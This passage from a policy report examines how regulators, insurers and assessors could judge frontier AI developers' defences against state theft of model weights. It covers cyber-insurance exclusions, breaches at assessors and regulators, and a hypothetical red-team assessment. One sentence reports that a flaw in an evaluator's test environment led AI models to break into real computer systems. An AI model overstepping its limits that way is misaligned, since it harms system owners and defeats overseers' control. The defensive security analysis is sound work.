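| No. 2 | Those that are part of a war or the immediate preparation for one, and those that do major harm to a country's essential services, security or defence | Yes, up to a special limit; not at all if the policy leaves that limit blank |
| No. 3 | The same | Yes, up to the policy's full limit |
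| No. 4 | The same, except that losses on computers outside the harmed country stay covered | Yes, up to the policy's full limit |

The 2023 clauses define a state "cyber operation" to include copying information. The LMA's original November 2021 wording, in *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2*, covered only disrupting, denying, degrading, manipulating or destroying it. Under that definition, copying a file and leaving it intact probably wasn't a cyber operation. The revision made Exclusion No. 1 much worse for anyone worried about stolen weights.

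Nos. 2 to 4 exclude an attack that does major harm to "the security or defence" of a state, and a developer that wants its weights protected at SL4 or SL5 has usually argued that their theft would do such harm. The insurer's case for not paying therefore gets stronger as the stolen model gets more dangerous. No. 4 makes one exception, for computers outside the harmed country. If the thief took a copy from a data centre in Norway and the harm fell on the United States, the loss would stay covered.

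A recruited employee who copied the weights for a foreign intelligence service would also count as carrying out a cyber operation, since the definition includes any use of a computer at a state's direction. An employee who carried a server out of the building might not, but few cyber policies cover that kind of theft.

Lloyd's has since tightened its rules. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) bars syndicates from using non-compliant clauses and, from 2025, from covering cyberattacks that form part of a conventional war unless they sell that cover as a separate, explicit product. Syndicates must also tell Lloyd's twice a year which types of clause they have used, so Lloyd's could tell a regulator how common No. 1 is. DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) notes that some syndicates thought the 2022 rules put them at a disadvantage, because insurers elsewhere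 didn't have to follow them. According to Simmons & Simmons, many of those insurers still use war exclusions close to wording from before the Second World War. After the Merck ruling, some may be covering state attacks without meaning to, and so without having assessed the risk.

### Who decides that a state did it

The insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. Some of the 2023 wordings don't address how to attribute an attack. Under those that do, the insurer and the customer consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" they have, which may include a formal statement by the government of the country where the affected computer is. The 2021 wording was less favorable to customers because it gave priority to the government's view and let the insurer withhold payment while that view was pending.

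Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) calls attribution "tricky", and attributing a theft of model weights is harder than that word suggests. The NSA might know within a week which intelligence service took them but have good reasons to keep that secret for ten years. The insurer would then need its own investigators. In the Merck case, the insurers hired Kroll, a security consultancy, which concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia were very likely responsible. Merck disputed that, and the courts never had to decide.

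Under a clause like No. 1, an insurer has good reason to pay for expertise on state attackers after a theft, to show that it owes nothing, but very little reason to pay for it beforehand, to find out whether the defences would hold. A developer has a reason not to look hard for evidence that a state was involved, because finding it could defeat its claim.

### AI exclusions and specialist insurers

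Insurers have meanwhile begun to exclude AI itself. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that by July insurers appeared to be preparing to use such exclusions more widely. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers hadn't checked their policies.

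These exclusions mostly concern harm that an AI system does to other people, but they could still matter after a theft. If criminals used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital might sue the developer, and the developer's liability insurer could invoke the AI exclusion.

A few young companies, by contrast, sell cover for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in 2025, has written a standard for AI agents and has agents audited and tested against it before insuring them. Armilla, which works with Lloyd's underwriters, assesses AI products and covers losses when they perform worse than promised. This is closer to what a regulator would want from an insurer, because someone examines the system first and the insurer pays if the examination was wrong. But both companies assess how a customer's AI product behaves. Neither is known for judging whether an intelligence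 service could steal a frontier model, and to do that they would have to hire from the same small pool of people as everyone else.

Frontier developers have struggled to buy much insurance of any kind. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover the $1.5 billion it paid to settle a copyright case (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its IPO filing warned investors that existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The filing also said that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe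 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). A company selling shares has good reason to list risks broadly, but the point about expertise is hard to dispute.

### A $300 million policy and a stolen model

Suppose a developer has revenue of $32.6 billion a year, twice what EconoTimes reports for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and a cyber policy with a $300 million limit, the highest figure reported for OpenAI's AI cover. A foreign intelligence service copies the weights of its best model, and the developer finds out. The amounts below are guesses, meant only to show the scale.

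| Loss | Amount | Would a typical cyber policy pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, lawyers and notices to customers | $50 million | Yes |
| Replacing suspect hardware and rebuilding the network | $500 million | Perhaps half |
| Losing 5% of a year's revenue to competitors using the copy | $1.63 billion | Usually not |
| Training a successor early to regain the lead | $2 billion | No |
| Total | $4.18 billion | About $300 million |

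The policy would pay about 7% of the loss, and it leaves out harm to the public. The biggest items are uninsured because cyber policies generally pay to respond to an attack and get the business running again, and the business never stopped. They rarely pay for the lost value of the customer's own secrets. *Cyberinsurance and Acts of War* (Schneier, 2019) quotes a passage stating that no cyber policy covers the full range of cyber losses, which includes intellectual property damage.

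Now look at it from the insurer's side. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a state steals the weights and the developer notices. How much the insurer should care depends on the clause:

- With No. 3 or No. 4, the expected claim is $15 million a year. A $5 million assessment could easily be worth buying.
- With No. 2 and a special limit of $25 million, it is $1.25 million, and the assessment costs four times that.
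- With No. 1, it is nothing.

A single insurer's expected loss would usually be less than $15 million a year, because large policies are usually split. If twenty insurers took equal shares, each would expect to lose $750,000 a year. They could divide the cost of an assessment or rely on the insurer that leads the group, but that insurer would have to be willing to organise the assessment.

The developer may not care much either. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so a $300 million policy would equal about 0.2% of that. An ordinary company that can't get insurance may lose a loan or a big customer, but Anthropic could refuse an insurer's demands and cover its own losses.

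### What would make an insurer's judgment count

There are good precedents for insurers as inspectors. Hartford Steam Boiler has inspected boilers since 1866 because it pays when they explode. Cyber insurers have some of the same power over ordinary customers. S&P found that they have cancelled contracts with companies that failed to meet security standards. An insurer that covers many industries also doesn't depend on any one developer the way a specialist security firm does.

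That independence has limits. The developer still chooses its insurer, so a strict one may lose the business to a lenient one. Some insurers also have ties to the companies they would judge. Munich Re and Allianz, for example, joined Google in 2021 to offer cyber insurance to Google's cloud customers. These ties look manageable, and weaker than a 14% shareholding. Insurers' lack of exposure to loss is the bigger problem.

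The usual proposal is a public backstop, in which the government pays the part of a loss that is too large for insurers. The United States has had one for terrorism since 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, and in a large enough attack the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. In 2022 the Treasury and CISA asked for comments on a similar arrangement for catastrophic cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but Congress doesn't appear to have created one. The debate has since widened to AI, and *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to build an American market for AI insurance.

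A government backstop designed to speed up AI adoption wouldn't necessarily make insurers good judges of security. If the government took over all losses from state attacks, insurers would have even less reason to study them. Insurers have to bear a substantial first part of the loss. For example, they might pay the first $200 million after any theft of weights, whoever the thief was, with the government covering most of the rest up to a fixed amount. With the same 5% risk, this would cost insurers $10 million a year on average, enough to justify a serious test. The law would also have to require developers to buy the cover, since the richest ones could otherwise do without it.

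The policy should pay a fixed sum for a confirmed theft. That would avoid years of argument about what a copied model is worth, and the payout wouldn't depend on who stole it. It would also reward a developer for looking for thefts and reporting them, which hardly anything else does now. Someone with access to classified evidence would have to confirm the theft, so the policy would probably need a small panel of people with security clearances.

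The weakness of insurers as judges is that a theft by a state, unlike a boiler explosion, can go unnoticed. If the developer detects only one in five such thefts, insurers pay for only one in five, and the problem gets worse as attackers get better. Insurers that stand to lose money from state attacks could become decent judges of whether a developer meets SL3 and could usefully contribute to judging SL4, but the attackers at SL5 are the most likely to go undetected and so never lead to an insurance claim.

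For now, a customer or regulator who hears that a developer is insured should ask to see the policy's clause on cyber operations, any special limit for state attacks, and the report of any test the insurer ordered.

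## Assessors and regulators as targets of espionage

A report on a serious test of a developer's defences is also a guide to stealing the developer's model weights, whoever ordered the test. It describes where the copies are, which layers protect them, what the testers tried and what the developer hasn't fixed yet. A state attacker would otherwise spend much of an operation finding this out. The attacker can also skip the attacks that the report lists as failed.

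Such a report is also much easier to smuggle out than a model. Under RAND's example limit on outgoing data, a one-terabyte model would take centuries to leak, while a two-megabyte report would take five hours.

An assessor with several clients is a better target than any one of them. Suppose a foreign service has a 5% chance of getting one developer's security files in a year, and a 20% chance of breaking into a small firm that assesses five developers. On average, attacking the developer yields 0.05 sets of files and attacking the firm yields one. These percentages are invented, but a firm with five clients would have to be five times as hard to break into as a single developer for the two targets to be equally attractive. A service that wouldn't use one of its few OC5 operations against a single developer might use one against the firm.

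Assessors often hold access credentials for unreleased models too, and developers' staff open emails from them. If intelligence agencies have briefed an assessor, a foreign service could also learn from the assessor's notes which of its own methods those agencies have discovered.

### Thefts from governments and a testing firm

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran background checks for most federal agencies, disclosed two related thefts by intruders whom US officials linked to China. They had taken personnel records on 4.2 million people and background-check records on 21.5 million, along with 5.6 million people's fingerprints. The background-check records included applicants' answers about money, drugs and foreign contacts, which would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to recruit and how. The intruders had been in OPM's systems for about eleven months,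 and an earlier group had taken manuals describing those systems. OPM's director resigned, and the government moved background checks to a new bureau whose computers the Pentagon would run. Many of the former insiders an oversight body might want to hire today applied for their clearances before 2015, so the body should assume that a foreign service has read their forms.

Five years later, FireEye (2020), the security firm that then owned Mandiant, announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen the tools its testers used. DW reported that the attacker had mainly looked for information about FireEye's government customers, though the firm had seen no sign that customer data had been stolen. The attacker may have targeted FireEye mainly to reach its clients. FireEye published hundreds of countermeasures against the stolen tools, and its investigation exposed the SolarWinds campaign. The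 malicious SolarWinds update had been circulating since the spring, so the intruders may have had access for months. Few assessors could investigate a break-in as well as FireEye did.

The closest parallel to a regulator's file on a frontier developer is CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool. High-risk American chemical plants used this online system from 2007 to 2023 to send the government their vulnerability assessments and security plans. In January 2024, intruders had access for two or three days to a device connected to the system. CISA (2024) told the plants that it had found no evidence of stolen data, that it had encrypted the files, and that the intruders couldn't have seen the keys.

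According to a less reassuring notice to Congress, which Grassley (2025), a US senator, attached to a letter, CISA had found copies of the keys inside the same environment, although it believed the design hid them. The system was so old and gave so little visibility that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". The system also held personal details of 506,191 people whom the plants had submitted for terrorism checks. Intruders had compromised a second CISA system as well.

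The programme behind the tool had expired in July 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft After Hacker Breached CSAT*, but CISA still held its files six months later. The agency took the system offline on the day it found the intrusion but didn't send the plants its formal notice until June. It couldn't write to the vetted workers because it had never collected their addresses. In March 2025 Grassley was still asking for the results of the investigation.

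### The Treasury and the OCC

In December 2024 the US Treasury disclosed that Chinese state hackers had accessed some of its unclassified documents through an outside supplier. SC Media's *Over 150K Treasury OCC emails compromised in almost two-year breach* reports that the hackers targeted the Treasury's sanctions office and the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. That committee collects confidential information from companies about their owners, technology and government work, as an AI regulator might.

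The intrusion at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises banks, lasted far longer. Hackers had access to its email from May 2023 until February 2025, and about 148,000 emails were exposed, according to SIFMA's *Financial Groups Urge Administration to Address Pattern of Data Security Lapses*, a statement by four financial trade groups. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that banks regularly send the OCC assessments of their own weaknesses. Two months after the breach was discovered, the OCC still hadn't told them whether the stolen emails included any of these assessments.

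The OCC's first account badly understated the breach. On 26 February the OCC (2025) reported "a limited number" of affected accounts and no sign of any impact on the financial sector. On 8 April it told Congress that the hackers had reached highly sensitive information about banks' finances, and its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". Some banks learned the severity of the breach from the press.

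JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sending the OCC information electronically, while Citigroup, which was under an OCC order, continued to send it. OCC examiners working inside the banks could still read what they needed there, which is a good argument for leaving files with the company. The OCC hired outside reviewers and later reorganized to give technology and security a higher place, according to The National CIO Review's *Banks Pull Back After OCC Hack, Now the Regulator Is Rethinking Security*.

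The trade groups demanded that regulators meet the same security standards as the companies they supervise, let companies keep control of sensitive data, tell them about breaches, and collect only what is necessary. These demands are sensible, even though banks have an obvious interest in giving regulators less data. A frontier developer could reasonably make all four.

### AI evaluators and regulators in 2026

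There is no public case yet of a foreign intelligence service breaking into an AI evaluator, but attacks on METR in 2026 were a warning. In March, thieves stole a key through an app that a researcher had put on a personal cloud machine, and they used it for three weeks (METR, 2026). The key gave access only to public models. In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff.

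Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases, to which somebody had mistakenly added output from sensitive models. An outside researcher reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never used it. METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated, then separated them from its internal systems and hired a security lead. METR already took security seriously before these incidents, and the attackers were probably much less capable than an intelligence service.

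In April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, along with details from a breach at another company. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. The group could use the model but didn't have its weights. One person's access at an evaluator had apparently helped outsiders use a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely.

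An assessor's mistake can affect several developers even without a spy. Martin reported in August 2026 that the same fault in Irregular's test environment had led models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to break into real computer systems (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients.

Regulators have been hacked too. According to CERT-EU (2026), the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, thieves took about 92 gigabytes in March from a cloud account behind the European Commission's public websites, and five days passed before the Commission's security team received alerts. The Commission said its internal systems were unaffected, and there is no sign that the thieves got AI Office files. A Dutch government letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Justitie en Veiligheid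 en van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), reports that attackers exploited a flaw in phone-management software at the Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the country's oversight of algorithms.

### What the rules protect today

| Holder | Who may see the material | Protection from intruders | Must it tell the developer about a break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES, under SB 53 | Staff with a specific need to know, for reports on internal use of models | "All necessary precautions", with no technical standard | No such duty in SB 53's reporting rules |
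| New York's DIGIT, under the RAISE Act | The office, and agencies it shares reports with | No published technical standard | No known duty |
| EU AI Office | Officials bound by professional secrecy, even after they leave | "Adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures, and deletion once the data is no longer needed | No known duty, but the Commission must tell CERT-EU within 24 hours |
| CHECK firms | Testers with SC clearance, and NCSC | A basic security certificate | Depends on the contract |
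| CMMC assessors | The assessment team | An audit against 110 requirements | Depends on the contract |

SB 53's text, on Counsel Stack, exempts developers' incident reports, their internal-use assessments and employees' tips from public-records requests. Before passing on incident reports or tips, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to a developer's cybersecurity and to national security. The law explicitly requires protection from unauthorized access only for the internal-use assessments. New York modelled much of the RAISE Act on SB 53, and both laws share a weakness in that their rules mostly cover what officials may disclose.

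The EU has the best rules on paper. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it adequately and delete it. But it doesn't define "adequate" protection, and reporting an incident to CERT-EU within 24 hours doesn't help a developer that isn't told about it.

American law already exempted both the chemical plants' files and the OCC's bank examinations from public-records requests. Those exemptions stop journalists and competitors, who have to ask for a document, but they don't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it.

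The accreditation schemes set technical requirements, but not for resisting state attackers. CMMC's private assessors don't have to meet the extra Level 3 requirements for resisting advanced persistent threats. In California, a cybersecurity lapse can count against an IVO, but an attacker may already have the file by then.

Sharing developers' confidential reports increases the risk from espionage. If states adopted Narayan's shared platform for these reports, a single break-in could expose every state's copies. States could use the platform to share only their conclusions and leave out the technical details.

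### What to hold, where and for how long

The body that appoints an assessor should hold as little as it can:

| Material | Where it stays | How long | Minimum protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, scope and date | Appointing body | Permanently | SL2 |
| Numbered list of unfixed problems with deadlines, but no technical details | Appointing body, on a computer with no network connection | Until the developer fixes them | SL3 |
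| Full report, network diagrams and test logs | A reading room at the developer | Until the next assessment, or longer if the law requires it | The level the developer claims |
| Assessor's working notes | The same room | 30 days after the final report, unless the law requires longer | The same |
| Classified briefings | The intelligence agency | The agency decides | The agency's own rules |

A developer that keeps the full report could change it. To guard against this, the appointing body should keep a digital fingerprint of each file. This is a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone alters even one letter, and a thief could not learn the report's contents from it.

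California's AB 1405 complicates the time limits because it requires auditors to keep their records for at least ten years. The Government Operations Agency could let auditors leave an encrypted copy with the developer and keep the key in their own safe, so that a thief would have to steal from both places. The developer couldn't read the auditor's private notes but could destroy them, so the auditor should leave a second encrypted copy with a third party.

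An assessor who judges an SL4 claim should protect its technical files at SL4. This is easier than protecting a model's weights at that level, because only a few people have to read a report, while thousands of chips have to use the weights. RAND's four independent layers could be a guarded site, a room that two people must open together, a computer that never connects to a network, and encryption with the key kept elsewhere. The assessor would still have to consider tampered hardware and staff recruited as spies. For an SL5 claim, the files should stay inside the developer's own SL5 facility or a government one. Someone with no stake in the assessor should try to break in at least once a year.

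Assessors with several clients also have to keep each client's information separate. METR (2026) describes a workable system that sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows the developer. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them that saying "we don't have access to that" can itself reveal information. METR designed these rules mainly to stop leaks, so a security assessor that expects spies should build on them by using separate teams, computers and rooms for each developer.

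### Vetting, travel and breach notices

Some of the necessary rules for staff apply outside the office:

- The appointing body checks everyone's finances, foreign ties and past jobs before they see a file, and repeats the check every year or two.
- Staff report any unexpected offer of paid work, research funding or friendship from someone interested in their job. Reporting one must never count against them.
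- They declare foreign trips in advance and leave work devices at home. If they need a laptop, they borrow an empty one and hand it back for inspection.
- They don't name the developers they assess on social media or in a CV. The appointing body can publish the firm's name and the team's qualifications without identifying individuals.

These rules could easily become an excuse for suspecting anyone with family abroad. A foreign relative is a reason to ask questions and perhaps to restrict one assignment, but people born in a country often know the most about its intelligence service. A ban on all private travel would drive good assessors away. Someone who has just read an SL4 file should avoid countries whose services are likely to want it, but a clerk who handles only published verdicts doesn't need travel restrictions.

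Assessors and oversight bodies should report breaches much faster than CISA and the OCC did. They should phone the developer within 24 hours of suspecting that someone has reached their files, without waiting for proof. They should say which files the intruder could have reached and give weekly updates until the investigation ends. Early warning is worth some false alarms because it gives the developer time to change passwords, close known gaps and move copies of the weights. Until someone shows otherwise, both sides should assume the intruder has read everything, and the developer should stop relying on the earlier assessment of its security.

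### Can a two-person office do this?

A regulator with very few staff can't secure developers' files if it keeps them itself. Having one person watch a network around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays and fall ill. The two posts proposed for SB 53 at Cal OES couldn't answer developers' letters, read their reports and also run an SL4 network.

The office's staff could still meet the standard for a file they read on the developer's premises and never take away. Two people are enough to open a locked room together and write a short verdict, although they need a vetted substitute in case one is ill. The state's Cybersecurity Integration Center could monitor their computers, and the state's Military Department could test the office's security at the office's expense. According to a California Assembly analysis, the law restricts access to the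 records of such a test to people approved to work on the test or on the repairs.

Cal OES can't avoid holding some sensitive material, because developers have to send it summaries of their internal-use assessments and employees may send it tips with technical details. It should move these off any connected system as soon as they arrive. Email is the worst place to keep them, since years of routine messages made the OCC's email accounts valuable to intruders.

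An office that keeps no files depends on the company it supervises. In a dispute, the developer could lock the reading room and leave the office with little except fingerprints of documents it couldn't open. The law or the contract should therefore give officials entry within 24 hours, forbid the developer to destroy anything during an investigation, and treat a refusal as a failed assessment. If investigators need evidence for court, they can copy the relevant pages and ask an agency with a proper secure room to store them.

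## Assembling a team for one developer, and what it can conclude

Larch, an imaginary frontier developer, has told its regulator that it protects the weights of its newest model at SL4, the level meant to stop most ordinary operations by foreign intelligence services. The claim is ambitious, since Thiergart estimated in *Security* (May 2025) that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or getting to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. That estimate was one person's informal guess and is now old, but a regulator has little other evidence.

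The example assumes that a levy pays for the assessment and that Larch has agreed to a test on its live systems. The model's weights fill two terabytes, and Larch keeps copies in a data centre it owns and in a locked room it rents in another. The claim covers the weights but not the know-how behind them. Everyone on the team already has a clearance and no disqualifying ties, though arranging that could take a year in practice.

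### The team and its cost

| Role | People | Weeks each | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor, who pins down the claim and signs the verdict | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| Threat-led testers, who try to steal the weights | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| Intelligence analysts, who decide which service the testers imitate | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Hardware and data-centre specialists | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| Insider-threat specialists | 2 | 12 | 24 |
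| AI infrastructure engineers, who know where copies of weights end up | 2 | 14 | 28 |
| Total | 15 | | 248 |

About six of the fifteen need first-hand experience of state operations: both analysts, both insider-threat specialists and two of the testers. The others can be good commercial engineers.

The work would cost about $2.1 million at $1,730 a day, equivalent to a $380,000 salary, or about $5 million at $4,000 a day, a guess at what a commercial firm would charge for its best people. Equipment, travel, secure rooms, insurance and computing might add $500,000 to $2 million, bringing the total to between $2.6 million and $7 million.

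A bank pays far less for a threat-led test. SureCloud, a vendor, puts the price at £200,000 or more, and BAUER GROUP's compliance page, *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, gives €150,000 to €500,000 without a source. Larch's assessment costs more because it also covers chips, buildings and staff, and the attack lasts longer.

### The order of steps

1. Weeks 1 to 4: the lead auditor gets Larch to state the claim precisely, including which model, which copies and which attackers it covers.
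2. Weeks 5 to 10: the infrastructure engineers compare Larch's design and records with RAND's benchmark and search for stray copies. If they find one, the assessment stops here.
3. Weeks 11 to 16: the analysts choose a foreign service to imitate, and the testers turn its habits into a plan.
4. Weeks 11 to 22: the hardware and insider-threat specialists do their reviews.
5. Weeks 17 to 32: the testers attack.
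6. Weeks 33 and 34: the testers and Larch's defenders replay the attacks together.
7. Weeks 35 and 36: the team agrees on its wording and records any dissent.

Stopping at week 10 would cost about $190,000 to $440,000 in fees, so a regulator can reject a bad claim fairly cheaply. The full 36-week schedule is optimistic, because BAUER GROUP gives 9 to 14 months for a bank's test and the schedule includes no time for Larch to repair anything.

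The regulator's two experts would act as test managers, who watch the test and challenge the testers' plans. The European Commission recommends at least two test managers for each bank test, and strongly encourages authorities to keep them off other supervision of the same bank until the test ends. If the regulator followed that advice with only two experts, it would have nobody to do other supervision of Larch for eight months. It would need a third person or would have to let the test managers do that work too.

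### What the team can find before it attacks

RAND's SL4 benchmark, which includes everything from the lower levels, gives the engineers several things they can simply count or watch:

- At most 20 people can make copies of the weights, and at most 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network.
- Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to notice a malicious one.
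- A harmless program inside the protected area keeps trying to copy itself out to the internet, to test whether the isolation holds.
- The security team has about 100 people, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of capable state attackers.

Larch may therefore have more people who know about state attackers than the team assessing it. The lead auditor should interview these employees separately, since they may well know which weaknesses worry their employer.

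RAND's suggested limit on outgoing data would probably cause an argument. RAND suggests that hardware should limit all data leaving the protected area to something like 5% of the size of the weights per year. For two terabytes of weights, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token, the model could send out about 800 tokens a second, enough for perhaps sixteen users at once. A developer that serves millions of customers can't stay under this limit from one protected area, and even a busy group of AI agents inside the company would exceed it.

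RAND says the threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly about whether such limits help at all. The team should work out how long a thief would need at Larch's actual rate, and then ask what would stop the thief in that time, rather than fail Larch for missing the threshold.

The hardware specialists will probably find another gap. RAND wants developers to use chips that keep the weights encrypted and resist attackers with physical access, once such chips are available. Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that commercial designs still weren't meant to stop physical attacks, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the host computer's processor for part of their protection. Unless Larch has newer hardware, it has to rely on locks and on guards it doesn't employ to keep attackers away from the chips in the rented room.

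### Six failed attempts

Suppose the testers make six attempts and all of them fail. Two start from the internet, one from a supplier's account, one from an ordinary employee's laptop and one from an administrator's account. In the sixth, the testers try to walk into the rented data centre.

If an attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that six independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^6. The usual way to find the highest plausible value of p is to set that chance at 5% and solve:

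p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 1 − 0.607 = 0.393

After six failed attempts, attackers of equal skill could still have a success rate as high as about 39%. If the rate were any higher, six failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. At 39%, three such attacks in a year would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Twelve failed attempts would lower the limit to 22%, and 59 would lower it to just under 5%.

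A limit of 39% might be low enough for SL4, which is meant to stop only "most" OC4 operations. If "most" means more than half, even five straight failures would support the claim, because they put the limit at 45%. But each attempt would have to be as good as a real OC4 operation, and Larch's were not. Its six testers worked for 16 weeks, an average of 16 person-weeks for each attempt. An OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, has about 325 times as much labor. The calculation doesn't apply to attackers better than the testers, and Larch's claim is about such attackers.

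The attempts weren't fully independent either. The same six people made all of them, so a trick none of them knew was never tried. The EU's rules, in the text reproduced by Springlex (2025), let testers run attack scenarios one after another or at the same time, and in both cases defenders who catch one attempt may watch more closely for the others. The testers also had to obey the law, so they couldn't bribe a technician or threaten someone's family, as a foreign service could.

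The team could learn more from the same method by attacking each layer of defence separately. RAND recommends this, with the other layers assumed broken, and counts the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system. Six failed attempts on each of Larch's four layers would put the limit for each at 39%. If the layers were independent, an attacker of equal skill would get through all four at most about 2.4% of the time. But they may not be independent, since one recruited administrator might open two layers at once. Testing all four layers would take 24 attempts, though each would be shorter because the testers start partway in.

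### What red teams usually find

Six failures out of six would be unusual. CISA has published accounts of several exercises in which its red team attacked large organizations. In 2022 the team attacked a critical infrastructure organization with mature defences. It got into the network, moved between sites and reached computers next to the most sensitive systems. A second login check kept it out of one of those systems, and it ran out of time to carry out its plan for another. The defenders never noticed, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

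In 2023 CISA's team imitated a state attacker inside a federal agency and went undetected for about five months. In another exercise, reported in 2024, the team got into a critical infrastructure organization through a remote-control program that an earlier security assessor had left behind. Larch should therefore check what its own assessors leave on its network.

GAO reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had also found serious security weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two testers got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day.

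These cases probably overstate how often red teams win, because agencies publish the exercises others can learn the most from. The Bank of England's summaries of CBEST tests list common weaknesses but don't appear to give a success rate. None of the targets in these cases was as isolated as an SL4 system should be. The 2022 exercise is the closest to Larch's case, since the testers got most of the way to their goal before a control stopped them.

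A clean result at Larch could still mean either that the defences are excellent or that the testers weren't good enough. If the same team misses most of the planted weaknesses in an accreditation test, its six failures at Larch are very weak evidence that the defences are good.

### Do the experts know?

The team also has to judge things it can't test, such as whether a foreign service could recruit a technician. For these judgments it relies on experts, who disagree most at the levels relevant to state attackers.

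RAND's experts agreed strongly on what SL1 and SL2 require, differed modestly over SL3, and disagreed deeply over SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. They agreed more about which measures to include than about which mattered most. RAND looked for reasonable compromises, so a developer that meets the SL4 benchmark has met a compromise between experts who disagreed about what SL4 requires.

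Some of the disagreement reflects people's careers. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts about protecting AI know-how, some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought they were essential for defending against states. Only twenty people took part in the main workshop, but the finding is a warning to anyone choosing a team, because fifteen network engineers might pass Larch on the same evidence that might lead fifteen former intelligence officers to fail it.

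In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's judgment. The field must be regular enough for what the expert sees to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players can meet both conditions, but stock pickers generally can't. Kahneman and Klein also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgment is right.

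People who break into networks come closest to meeting the conditions. They try a method, learn within days or weeks whether it worked, and do this many times. Their sense of whether an attacker could get from an administrator's account to the weights is probably valuable if they have worked on similar systems. Defenders get much poorer feedback because they learn only about the intruders they catch. An auditor who approves a system may never find out that someone stole from it.

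Insider-threat specialists get the worst feedback on their judgments. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off for more than twenty years before his arrest in 2001. Anyone who had judged him trustworthy in 1985 would have waited sixteen years to learn of the mistake. Specialists in hardware tampering also get poor feedback, because cases are rare and often secret.

The disagreement in RAND's study fits this explanation, since the experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, where feedback is plentiful. It's also possible that some experts from secret agencies were right because they knew things the others didn't. Either way, nobody outside those agencies seems to get the feedback needed to become reliably good at judging an SL4 claim as a whole, and it isn't clear that many people inside them do.

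A regulator can create some feedback by having every team member write down, before each attempt, the probability that it will succeed. The lead auditor could score these predictions afterwards. Six attempts are too few to rank anyone, but the same people also test banks and cloud companies, where their predictions could be scored too. After a hundred predictions, a regulator would have a fair idea of whose predictions are reliable. This would improve judgments about networks much more than those about spies.

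### What the team could sign

A competent team should choose the strongest wording that its work supports:

| Wording | Work needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The listed measures existed and operated on the dates we checked." | Control audit | Whether they would stop any particular attacker |
| "We searched the listed systems and found no copy of the weights outside the protected areas." | Search by infrastructure engineers | Copies on systems nobody listed |
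| "We found no single failure that would defeat more than one of the four layers." | Reviews of design, hardware and staff | Failures that only a state knows about |
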